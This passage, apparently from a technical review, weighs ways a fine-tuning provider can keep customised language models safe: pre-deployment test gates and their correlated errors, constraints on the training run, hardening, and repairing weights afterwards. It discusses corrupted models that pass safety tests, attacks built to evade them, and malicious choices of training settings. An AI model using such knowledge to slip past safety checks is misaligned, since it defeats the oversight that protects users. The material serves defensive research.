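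With too few test requests, a model can do well or badly by luck. Qi and colleagues' test averaged 30 requests in each of 11 categories. Suppose a provider used 30 requests per category, allowed up to three harmful answers in each, and tested a model whose true failure rate was 5% in every category. The model would have about a 94% chance of passing any one category, but only about a 50% chance of passing all 11. A model with a true failure rate of 15% in one category would pass that category about a third of the time. With 300 requests per category and the same 10% threshold, the first model would almost always pass and the second would almost always fail. Running more requests costs little compared with training, so a provider has little excuse for using a small test.

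Testing the reference model on the same requests would make the result more useful. If both models give harmful answers to the same five requests, the customer's job probably didn't cause the problem, and refusing the job would punish the customer for a weakness in the provider's own model.

The gate's main weakness is that it covers only the requests in its set. Egler and colleagues found that several deliberately corrupted models looked fairly safe on a standard test. Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test is accurate and exclude attacks designed to pass it. Those choices are reasonable for studying contaminated or innocent data, but a provider also has to deal with customers who know about the test.

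### Two checks in series

Neither data screening nor the deployment gate catches everything, so it makes sense to use both. How much the second check adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose the data screen and the test of the finished model each miss 20% of harmful jobs. Out of 1,000 harmful jobs, 200 get past the screen. If the test's errors are independent of the screen's, the test misses 20% of those 200, and 40 harmful models reach customers. The combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

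Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 jobs are of a type that neither check can detect. Each check still misses 200 jobs in total, so it misses 100 of the other 900, or about 11%. Both checks miss all 100 undetectable jobs and about 11 of the rest, so the combined miss rate is now about 11%.

| Harmful jobs that neither check can detect | Harmful jobs that both checks miss | Correlation between the checks' errors |
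|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 0 |
| 50 of 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) | 0.21 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 111 (11.1%) | 0.44 |
| 150 of 1,000 | 153 (15.3%) | 0.71 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1 |

The last column gives the correlation ρ between the two checks' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If each check misses a share m of harmful jobs, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m).

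A provider can easily overlook this effect. In the row with 100 undetectable jobs, the gate would catch 80% of harmful jobs if tested on its own. In use, it checks only the 200 jobs that got past the screen, and it catches 89 of them, or about 44%. To find out what its gate adds, a provider has to test it on jobs that its data screen has already accepted.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about AI safety techniques in general. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

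There is good evidence that AI judges share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the mistakes language models made when choosing the better of two answers. Ten judges built on open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Two checks that each missed 20% of harmful jobs would together miss about 7% if their errors had a correlation of 0.21, and about 13% at 0.56. These estimates are only rough guides, because choosing between answers is a different task from judging a fine-tuning job.

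Buying the second judge from another company may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, and that using one after the other brought only small gains. The most promising combination may be a strong judge and a weaker one, since Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, though the weaker judge would miss more on its own.

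Data screening and a deployment gate should share fewer errors than two judges reading the same text, because screening checks the data and the gate tests the model's behaviour. An innocent customer's file can pass any content screen and still produce a model that fails the gate. A screen might also catch harmful examples that would affect the model only in situations the gate doesn't cover. Li and colleagues found that a defence at one phase of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another, which also supports having checks at more than one phase.

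But a provider's own choices can give both checks the same blind spot. Microsoft's documented checks use the same four categories for the data and for the model's answers, so harmful content outside them, such as advice on shoplifting, could get past both. Using the same AI model to judge both the data and the answers could have a similar effect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software security, where flaws can survive every stage if the same kind of AI model writes, defends and tests the code.

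Repeating a check can help when its errors vary from one attempt to the next. Egler and colleagues had their auditor examine each job ten times, then gave the ten reports to another copy of the auditor, which made the final decision. When the auditor had access to the data and both models, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%, though about half of the harmful jobs still got through. All the copies were the same model, so the improvement came from averaging out random errors.

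A second check also produces more wrong refusals, especially when the two checks make independent errors. If each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless jobs, the two together refuse 9.75% of them if their errors are independent, but only 5% if their errors are identical. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 jobs, 20 of them harmful. If each check detects 80% of harmful jobs and errors are independent, adding the second check would stop about three more harmful jobs and wrongly refuse about 47 more harmless ones.

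## The case for constraining the training run

A provider that refuses a job also refuses the legitimate task in it. Supporters of training constraints would rather accept the data and control what the model learns from them. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, write this aim as an optimisation problem:

minimise L(θ + Δθ; task data)

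subject to L(θ + Δθ; safety data) ≤ L(θ; safety data) + ε

L is the training penalty, and θ and Δθ are again the reference model's weights and the change to them. The safety data pair harmful requests with refusals, and ε is how much worse the provider will let the model become at refusing them. Ordinary fine-tuning solves only the first line.

Only the provider can constrain the training run, because it runs the training code. A customer who can only upload a file cannot switch the constraint off. The survey by Huang and colleagues treats the provider's full control of the run as a standard assumption for research on defences.

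The provider also doesn't need to guess what the customer intended, because the same constraint is appropriate for all three kinds of customer. An innocent customer gets a safer model, a customer with contaminated data still gets a working chatbot, and, if the constraint holds, a malicious customer gets a model that has learnt little of what they wanted.

Wrongly flagging harmless examples should also do less damage with a constraint than with a screen. If a screen flags them, the customer may lose the whole job, whereas a constraint would still let the model learn part of what it otherwise would have from those examples.

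### Adding safety examples

The simplest constraint puts some safety data into the run and minimises a weighted sum:

L_task + ρ · L_safety

A larger ρ gives refusals more weight. Training on the safety set takes less computation than repeating the original refusal training, because the set can be small. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 100 safety examples alongside 1,000 from the customer, whose task was to sort film-review sentences into positive and negative. It measured the harmful score, the share of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model labels unsafe. Most of the studies below use the same measure, but with different moderation models and requests, so their scores are not comparable.

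When 5% of the customer's examples were harmful, mixing in safety examples kept the harmful score at 3.1%, compared with 34.9% for plain training. When 25% were harmful, the score reached 37.5%, compared with 53.8%. A fixed amount of safety data therefore works when few of the customer's examples are harmful, but is not enough when many are. The provider can add more, but Huang and colleagues point out that the safety set then has to grow with the customer's dataset, which makes training more expensive.

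*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the model on safety data and training it on the customer's data, instead of mixing the two. With too few steps on the safety data, this alternation became unstable and protected less well, so the team added a penalty on how far the weights drift in each phase.

The choice of safety examples also matters. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The best overall method in the paper was to interleave the training data with safety examples to which an aligned model and a misaligned one assign very different probabilities.

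### Penalising distance from the reference model

A provider can also penalise the tuned model for answering differently from the reference model. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P_ref(y) · log [P_ref(y) / P_tuned(y)]

P_ref(y) and P_tuned(y) are the probabilities the two models give y, and the sum runs over every possible y. Suppose the reference model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time. If the tuned model does the same, D is zero. If its refusals fall to 50%, D is about 0.37, and if they fall to 10%, D is about 1.76. The provider adds λD to the task penalty, where λ sets the strength of the constraint.

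This penalty also resists the changes the customer is paying for when it is applied to everything the model writes. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that a weak penalty failed to preserve refusals and a strong one stopped the model from learning the task. Its solution is to put tighter constraints on the tokens that matter for safety and leave the others mostly free. Qi and colleagues had earlier done something similar with the first few tokens of each answer.

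In their version, the constraint has no effect on the first training step, because the tuned model is still identical to the reference model. A few large steps could break the safeguards before the constraint takes hold, so they increase the step size gradually over the first ten steps. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026), which supports this approach, concedes that constraints on tokens may not be enough on their own.

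### Removing the part of a gradient that opposes safety

A weighted sum can still leave the model worse at refusing, because the task may simply outweigh the safety data. Yi and colleagues designed a method called SafeGrad to prevent this. At each step it computes one gradient from the customer's data, g_task, and another from the safety data, g_safety. If their product is negative, the two conflict, and SafeGrad replaces the task gradient with

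g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safety) / ‖g_safety‖²] · g_safety

where ‖g_safety‖² is the product of the safety gradient with itself.

A model with two weights might have a task gradient of (3, −2) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). Their dot product is 3 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2. Both are gradients of penalties, so the negative product means that a step that improves the task would make refusals worse. A weighted sum with ρ = 1 gives (3, −1), which still makes refusals worse, but more slowly. SafeGrad instead calculates (3, −2) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). The second weight no longer moves, so a small step leaves the safety penalty almost unchanged. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, and with ρ = 1 the final update is (3, 1), which improves refusals slightly.

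Removing the conflict between the gradients slows progress on the customer's task. For a small step, that progress is proportional to the dot product of the task gradient and the update. The product is 13 for the original gradient and 9 for (3, 0), a loss of about 31%. Real gradients conflict less than those in this example. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between real gradients, which is −1 for directly opposed gradients and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.16, removing the conflict reduces progress by less than 3%.

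In tests on Gemma-3-4B, SafeGrad reduced the average harmful score from 49.4% to 4.0%, and the score barely rose as the share of harmful data increased. Part of the reduction comes from the safety penalty, which is the KL divergence from the reference model, computed only on safety data. With just ten safety examples, this version scored 4.6%, whereas a version that copied written refusals scored 31.5%. The reference model's probabilities for every possible next token contain much more information than a single refusal.

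On harmless data, however, the cosine was 0.02. With no conflict to remove, the surgery does almost nothing for an innocent customer's model, which depends on the added safety gradient instead. This fits the finding by Guo and colleagues that examples with little conflict can do as much damage as examples with a lot. A constraint that acts only on conflict therefore suits contaminated data better than ordinary drift.

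### Freezing part of the model

Freezing sets Δθ to zero for chosen weights, so training cannot change them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SPPFT as a method that freezes the entire layers that matter most for safety. Other methods freeze individual weights.

The weakness of freezing weights is that training can still change the model's behaviour through the remaining weights, a problem Wei and colleagues had already encountered. Kim and colleagues tested a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B with harmful requests, including some disguised to get past the safeguards. After ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 53.8% of the requests succeeded. Freezing 10% of the weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half still left it at 18.4%.

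Their explanation is that safety information is spread over many weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, therefore rewrites each table of weights W as

W̃ = WU

U is a rotation calculated from the model's internal state while it processes harmful requests and refusals. It changes the coordinates so that the information about refusals sits in fewer numbers, without changing what the model computes. The method then freezes the 10% of numbers to which refusals are most sensitive and trains the rest. With the same share frozen, the success rate of harmful requests fell to 14.7%.

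The rotation may matter less than that comparison suggests. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests succeeded 20.8% of the time after fine-tuning on school maths problems. Choosing the most safety-sensitive of the original weights and freezing them provided most of the benefit, reducing the rate to 9.2%. Adding the rotation reduced it further, to 6.9%.

### Surgery: a penalty on attention

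*Surgery* constrains a feature of the model's internal workings instead of its answers or weights. Language models contain many attention heads, the components that set how much each token draws on the others. Heads often give one token, usually the first, a disproportionate share of attention, and researchers call that token an attention sink. For each head h, the method calculates

d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

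where α_h is the average attention that the head gives to the sink. A positive d_h means that the head relies on the sink more when the text contains a harmful answer. Training then minimises

L_task + λ · average of max(0, d_h) over all heads

so heads with a negative d_h incur no penalty.

The evidence that positive heads cause harmful behaviour is thin, since in one test their number rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data went from zero to half. The constraint still gave good results. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 maths examples of which 10% were harmful, it cut the harmful score from 27.6% to 8.9%. With no harmful examples, it cut the score from 15.1% to 5.5%, so unlike gradient surgery, it also helps customers whose data is harmless. It added about three minutes to an 11-minute job, while SafeGrad took almost an hour and a half.

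A stronger penalty is not always safer. On Qwen2.5-14B, increasing λ from 300 to 500 raised the harmful score from 11.3% to 22.2% and lowered maths accuracy by four points. A provider would have to find the right strength for each model it offers.

### Hardening the model before any customer arrives

All the methods so far add work to every job. A provider can instead change the original refusal training, once, so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, introduced this idea for harmful fine-tuning. They had noticed that training on contaminated data shifts the model's internal representations of harmful requests, so they trained the model to keep refusing despite such shifts:

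min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L_safety(w, ε)

Here w is the model's weights, ε is a disturbance added to its internal state, and ρ limits the disturbance's size. At each step, the method finds the disturbance that most damages refusals, then adjusts the weights to withstand it. This doubles the time each step takes. The original results were modest. With 10% harmful data, Llama-2-7B's harmful score was 48.2% with the method and 55.2% without it.

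Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the harmful training itself. If f is the penalty on refusals and h the penalty on harmful answers, their method minimises

f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The expression inside the inner brackets is the model after one small step of training on harmful answers. The outer brackets therefore measure how much the model would learn from that step, and the method keeps this amount small. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score fell from 33.7% to 8.3%. The provider needs harmful examples to simulate the training step, but 50 were enough.

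The economic argument for hardening is strong. In these tests, Booster lengthened refusal training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours but added no time to a customer's job, which took 0.10 hours. A constraint that doubled the length of every job would add the same amount of time after about 13 customers, and a large provider may have thousands.

The drawback of hardening is that the provider fixes the protection before seeing any data. Booster's harmful score rose from 4.8% when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful to 25.5% when 20% was, which the Booster paper calls a common weakness of hardening. The score also rose with the number of examples, reaching 50.9% with 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful.

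### Antibody: giving suspect examples less weight

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines hardening with a constraint on every job. Its hardening resembles Booster's, except that it recalculates the strength of the extra term at each step. The hardening is meant to leave the model where the loss on harmful answers is flat, so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. Small gradients can still add up over a long job, so the method also weights each of the customer's examples.

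For a request x with the customer's answer y, the method calculates

r = log [P(y | x) / P(refusal | x)]

This score is high if the model finds the customer's answer much likelier than a standard refusal. Each example in a batch then gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If a batch contains two examples with scores of 2 and −1, and τ is 1, the first gets about 95% of the weight and the second about 5%. No outside classifier is involved, since the model's own safety training supplies the judgement.

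That is dangerous because, as the model drifts, it assigns refusals a lower probability, so harmful examples gain weight and speed up the drift. To counter this, Nguyen and colleagues add a third component, which simulates a harmful training step during hardening and teaches the model to refuse even after that step.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 maths examples, 20% of them harmful. The results show what each component contributes.

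| Training method | Harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Hardening only | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Hardening and weighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| All three components | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Neither hardening nor weighting was enough without the other parts. The full method also kept the harmful score below 1% on newer Qwen and Gemma models. It did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, where the score was 24.2%, lower than with plain training (39.5%) but higher than with Lisa (11.4%). Harmful requests may be harder to tell from ordinary ones in such a dataset than among maths problems, which would make the weights less reliable. This is a serious weakness for a provider, because requests to a general chatbot are more like AlpacaEval's instructions than like maths problems.

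### What the customer's task loses

A constraint that prevented all learning would leave the model safe but useless to the customer, so the teams also report accuracy on the customer's task.

| Constraint | Customer's task | Accuracy with plain training | Accuracy with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, as tested in *Vaccine* | Film reviews | 94.4% | 85.4% |
| Vaccine | Film reviews | 94.4% | 93.8% |
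| Booster | Film reviews | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| SafeGrad | Film reviews | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| WSR-Tune | School maths | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Surgery | School maths | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Antibody | School maths | 10.9% | 15.1% |

Apart from the nine points lost with the KL penalty, which hardly changed the harmful score, these losses are small, and scores on some tasks even improved. Huang and colleagues suspect these improvements arose because the ordinary refusal training in their experiments had made the model refuse harmless questions too, and hardening avoided some of this. If so, part of the gain comes from a poor starting point, and a provider whose reference model is already well trained shouldn't expect that part. Methods also tend to look worse in comparisons run by other teams. Kim and colleagues, for example, found that Lisa cut maths accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 41.2% to 14.4%.

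The choice of tasks also makes the constraints look better than they are. Film reviews and maths problems have short correct answers, and most lie far from anything a model should refuse. A company that trains a chatbot to discuss medication doses or self-harm with nurses needs the model to answer questions that resemble the safety data, so its task would conflict much more with the constraint. On AlpacaEval, Antibody lowered task performance from 61.4% to 58.1%. Harmful score and task accuracy also don't measure over-refusal.

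### When customers choose the training settings

The provider controls less of the run than supporters of this approach suggest, because customers can choose some of the settings. More epochs mean more steps away from the reference model, and a higher learning rate makes each step larger. *Antidote* (2024) tested two forms of hardening, including Vaccine, and two constraints on the run, including Lisa. With all four, models tended to have higher harmful scores when the learning rate or the number of epochs was large. Customers could choose such settings maliciously, or innocently while trying to improve the model.

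Most published results don't address this, because researchers tend to reuse the same settings. The main film-review tests of Vaccine, Booster and Antibody all used 20 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) used the same values for every defence it compared.

Supporters can reply that the provider decides which training settings customers can choose. It can fix the learning rate, cap the number of epochs and offer only the combinations under which it has tested the constraint. Newer methods also allow a wider range of settings. Nguyen and colleagues found that Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10% from 10 to 100 epochs and began to rise sharply only at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times their usual value.

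This reply would be stronger if the dangerous settings were useless to honest customers anyway, and *Surgery* offers some support for that. At ten times its usual learning rate, the method's harmful score rose to 23.3%, but its maths accuracy fell to 6.2%, so nobody who wanted a maths tutor would choose that rate. In the same test, however, a rival constraint called AsFT reached 71.7% accuracy, the best result at any learning rate. *Antidote* also argues that some tasks need a high learning rate and many epochs. A strict menu of settings would therefore exclude some legitimate work, though it would perhaps turn away fewer customers than refusing them based on their data.

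The provider would also have to repeat its tests for every model and constraint it offers, since the safe range differs between them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that repairing a model after training gives the provider more control here, because the customer's settings have already had their effect by then.

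## The case for repairing the weights afterwards

A provider that relies on weight repair lets the customer's fine-tuning job finish with the customer's chosen settings, then edits the resulting weights. Because the provider has the reference model, it can calculate exactly how much training changed each weight. It tries to undo the part of the change that weakened refusal and keep the part that taught the model the customer's task.

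A provider can repair a model without judging the customer's data. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safe LoRA* that their repair requires no assumption about whether the customer is benign or malicious. *Antidote* argues that a repair should work regardless of the learning rate or number of epochs used in fine-tuning, because it acts on the harmful weights however they arose. Most repairs take minutes or less.

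Providers can also repair models that are already in use. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training constraint is hard to apply to a model that someone has already tuned and released. If a provider found a new weakness in a thousand customised models, it could repair them all without asking customers for their data again.

Supporters of repair can accept that an edited model needs a fresh safety test, since the provider has to run a deployment gate anyway. If critics object that a quiet repair leaves bad examples in the customer's file, the provider can tell the customer what it found. The best argument for repair is that an innocent customer could use the repaired model straight away, though its strength depends on how well the repairs work.

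### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, start from two copies of a model, one with safeguards and one without. The difference between their weights is the safety vector δ, and the repair adds a multiple of it to the tuned model:

δ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γδ

To make the unaligned model, the team removed the safeguards from a copy of the aligned one, which left two models that differ mainly in whether they refuse. Using the raw model from before chat training would have captured much more than safety in the difference, because chat training also teaches a model to be helpful. A provider would remove the safeguards once and use the same vector for every customer.

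Suppose a model has only two weights. The aligned model is (1, 4) and the unaligned one is (1, 1), so the safety vector is (0, 3). A customer's fine-tuning job produces (3, 2). The first weight has risen from 1 to 3, which is the change the customer wanted, and the second has fallen from 4 to 2, which is safety drift. Adding half the safety vector gives (3, 3.5), which restores most of the lost safety and leaves the task weight alone. Adding the whole vector gives (3, 5), which puts the second weight past its aligned value of 4.

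This over-corrects. The repaired model has more of whatever produces refusals than the reference model had, so it may start to decline harmless requests. The right multiple here is two-thirds, which gives (3, 4). In a real model, the provider can't determine this multiple from the weights, because their total movement along the safety vector combines the damage with changes from learning the task.

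Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: programming, school maths, and everyday instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models whose training had changed all the weights. To get the LoRA result, the team also deleted a random 30% of the changes from the customer's training and enlarged the rest to compensate. Task performance fell by about 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full training.

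The recovery was less complete on the team's own set of 550 questions, where the LoRA models' rate of unsafe answers fell from 33.6% to 12.2%, compared with 2.2% for the reference model. On a Vietnamese translation of the questions, a repair without the extra step lowered the rate from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the reference model. Half the vector was evidently too little for these models, as 3.5 was in the example.

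A stronger correction might have been better. For one model tuned on Chinese instructions, safety rose to the reference level as γ approached 1, and task performance changed little. But the task was to choose between possible causes and effects of everyday events. A model could do well on that and still refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses, so the result doesn't rule out over-correction.

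### Projecting the customer's update

Safe LoRA also compares aligned and unaligned weights, but uses the difference to alter the customer's update instead of adding something to it. For each layer that LoRA changed, Hsu and colleagues calculate

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is V's overall size. They usually take the published chat model as the aligned one and the published raw model as the unaligned one, so the method needs no data and no training. The repair multiplies the customer's update ΔW by C and measures how similar the result is to the original update. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the layer gets CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise the update stays as it was.

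The idea is that an update pointing away from V harms safety, and that projecting it onto V removes the harmful part. This explanation has a gap, because a projection ignores whether the update moves forwards or backwards along V. In the two-weight example, the customer's update is (2, −2) and the safety vector is (0, 3). A true projection of the update onto the vector is (0, −2), which would remove the change that learns the task and leave the change that harms safety.

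The results suggest that Safe LoRA may work more simply, mainly by choosing which layers to return to their original state. C also rescales the update, and can shrink it greatly when the differences between the two models are small or spread over many directions. When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on purely harmful data and then projected every layer, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 95.8% to 3.0%, the same as for the reference model. General quality was 6.34 on a ten-point scale, against 6.31 for the reference model. These scores are what one would expect if the repair had cancelled the training almost entirely.

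Repairing the weights afterwards could be very useful if the damage is in a few layers. In a more realistic test, the customer's data contained 1,000 dialogues with summaries and 100 harmful examples. Projecting just seven layers, about 11% of those that LoRA had changed, cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 45.5% to 8.8%. The score for summaries, which measures overlap with summaries written by people, fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 49.8%, compared with 34% before any fine-tuning.

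The method also worked well when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests, and the repair reduced this to 6.7%. The first figure overstates the drift because it counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse. GPT-4 rated the same answers only 2.25 out of 5 for harmfulness on average, and the repair lowered this to 1.09, near the minimum of 1.

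For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team had to project about 35% of the layers, and harmful requests still succeeded 10.3% of the time after fine-tuning on contaminated dialogues, down from 20.6%. They attribute this to the model's weaker original safety training, which makes V a poorer guide. A provider would have to find the right threshold for each model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) searched values from 0.1 to 1.0 for Safe LoRA on four model families.

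All of these repairs assume that safety can be separated from skill. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers some support. It compared the directions in which safety training changes a model's weights with the main directions of the existing weights. When the safety training used LoRA, the similarity was usually below 0.1, where zero means the directions are at right angles. With full training it was generally above 0.4. A safety patch made with LoRA should therefore leave most of the model's existing abilities intact. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing the part of a customer's fine-tuning that lay along safety directions also made the model worse at the customer's task. Both findings can be true, because a patch might preserve the model's earlier abilities but damage those added by the customer's fine-tuning.

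### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

*Antidote* deletes weights instead of shifting them. It runs the tuned model on 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers and gives each weight a score:

importance = |weight| × strength of the input that reaches it

A weight of 0.5 with an input of 4 scores 2, while a weight of −1 with an input of 1 scores 1. The method sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, and the model is then ready to test again.

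The effect was modest. On Llama-2-7B tuned on film reviews, with harmful examples making up 0% to 50% of the data, the average harmful score fell from 73.5% to 60.9%, and accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. Deleting 25% of the weights instead of 15% lowered the harmful score by only about two points, to 57.0%, but cut accuracy from 91.1% to 80.1%.

The method may not be finding specifically harmful weights. When the team chose the weights by running the model on harmless examples instead, the average harmful score was only 1.1 points higher. Weights that matter for harmful answers probably matter for most other answers too, which would also explain why accuracy on school maths dropped from 21.9% to 16.1%.

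The claim that pruning works independently of training settings is better supported, but it is too strong. As the learning rate increased from the lowest value tested to the highest, the harmful score rose from 53.5% to 68.8% after pruning, and from 52.3% to 77.3% under the training constraint Lisa. The pruned models' score did not rise steadily with more epochs, and it was slightly lower after 40 epochs than after five. Pruning is therefore less sensitive than Lisa to the customer's choices, but it can't undo all the damage from a high learning rate.

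A provider could combine the two approaches. Hardening the model with Vaccine before the customer's job and pruning it afterwards lowered the harmful score by a further 2.5 points on average, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

### Retraining on a single refusal

A provider can also repeat a tiny part of refusal training after the customer's fine-tuning job. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired tuned models by training them for ten epochs on one example, in which a general request for help getting past security checks is answered with a short refusal.

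They chose the example from 256 candidates by looking for one that, once the tuned model has trained on it, minimises

D(reference, repaired; harmful requests) + D(tuned, repaired; customer's task)

plus a small term that keeps the selection stable. D is the same KL divergence that some training constraints use. The repaired model should answer harmful requests as the reference model would and do the customer's task as the tuned model would.

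The table shows the results for harmless dialogue summaries, the task that caused the most drift. The percentages are harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Reference | Tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The quality of the summaries changed by 0.3 points at most. The recovery was about as strong after the team had trained the models on deliberately harmful data. Mistral's figure shows the limit of any repair that aims for the reference model. If the provider's own model answers almost a quarter of harmful requests, the repaired one won't be much safer.

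The method also worked on GPT-4.1, where the success rate of harmful requests fell from 12.4% to zero. The team did this through OpenAI's public service, using ten examples because that is the minimum it accepts. So this kind of repair doesn't require direct access to the weights.

The wording of the refusal mattered. In a test on a badly damaged Llama-2 model, at most 0.3% of harmful requests succeeded with each of three general refusals, compared with 16.4% with a refusal about malware and 12.4% with one about hate speech. Adding more safety examples hardly improved safety and noticeably worsened performance on the customer's task. Such a small safety gain would be surprising if a model had to relearn safety topic by topic.

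Zhang, He and colleagues explain it by examining the gradient that a refusal produces. Most of that gradient lies in very few directions. In each layer of the four models they examined, the 20 strongest directions held between 86% and 95% of its energy (the sum of squares). The gradient from one general refusal also overlapped with the average gradient from the whole set of candidates by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1, so one good refusal pushes the model in nearly the same direction as hundreds. The team also proves that, under fairly strong assumptions about the training penalty, the number of steps a repair needs depends on the number of important directions, not on the size of the model. In practice, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs.

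This fits the account by Guo and colleagues, in which a tuned model can still detect harmful requests and needs only a small adjustment to act on what it detects. It would be much harder to explain if fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to detect harm.

The same paper also measures over-correction directly. Instead of training on the refusal, the team added the strongest directions of the refusal's gradient to the weights, multiplied by a strength α. Below about 0.8, many harmful requests still succeeded. Between about 1.0 and 1.2, the model was safe and still good at its task. Above 1.2, it began to decline harmless requests, and its performance on the task fell quickly. The team found this narrow safe range on a single Llama-2 model, so a provider would need to test for over-refusal before relying on one setting for every customer.

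### One patch for many models

The repairs so far treat each tuned model separately or need a vector as large as the model itself. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, published in November, make a small patch once from the reference model and attach it to any model that someone has tuned from it. They record the reference model's internal state as it reads harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the two averages to get a safety direction v, scaled to length one. For each table of weights W that the patch covers in the reference model, they then calculate a fixed change:

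ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

The provider adds this change to the tuned model's weights. Suppose v is (0, 1), λ is 0.2 and the reference model's layer turns some input into (1, 4). The patch adds (0, 0.8). If the tuned model's layer turns the same input into (3, 2), the patched layer gives (3, 2.8). Like a safety vector, the patch adds the same amount to every tuned model, however far that model has drifted. The provider can store the patch as a small LoRA-style file and remove it if it causes problems.

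Han and Takahashi tested the patch on models that other people had tuned and published, which are closer to real customers' work than models a research team tunes itself. They scored each model on harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability, each out of 100, with higher scores better. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B had lost an average of 4.2 points across the four scores, and the patch restored 2.3 of those points, or about 55%. On harmful requests alone, the models had lost 4.9 points and the patch added 8.5, so they scored above the reference model, with little change in over-refusal. Finding v took a minute or two.

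The average combines very different models. One was the raw Llama model, which had no chat training, and some of the others had become safer than the reference model before the patch. Han and Takahashi also took the requests for finding v and the test requests from the same benchmarks, though they never used the same request for both. The patch might work less well on kinds of harm that those benchmarks don't cover.

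### Switching the repair on only when it is needed

A permanent repair affects every answer, including the great majority that have nothing to do with safety. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the repair in a separate add-on and uses it only for requests that look harmful.

To decide where the add-on should go, they enlarge and shrink one layer of the reference model at a time and count how often it declines harmless requests that sound alarming. The layer's score is

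(refusals when enlarged − refusals when shrunk) / size of the change

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13 scored +200 and the layer next to it −185. Enlarging layer 13 by 10% instead of shrinking it by 10% would produce about 20 more refusals, and the same change to its neighbour about 18 fewer. The method trains a LoRA add-on for the layers with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers.

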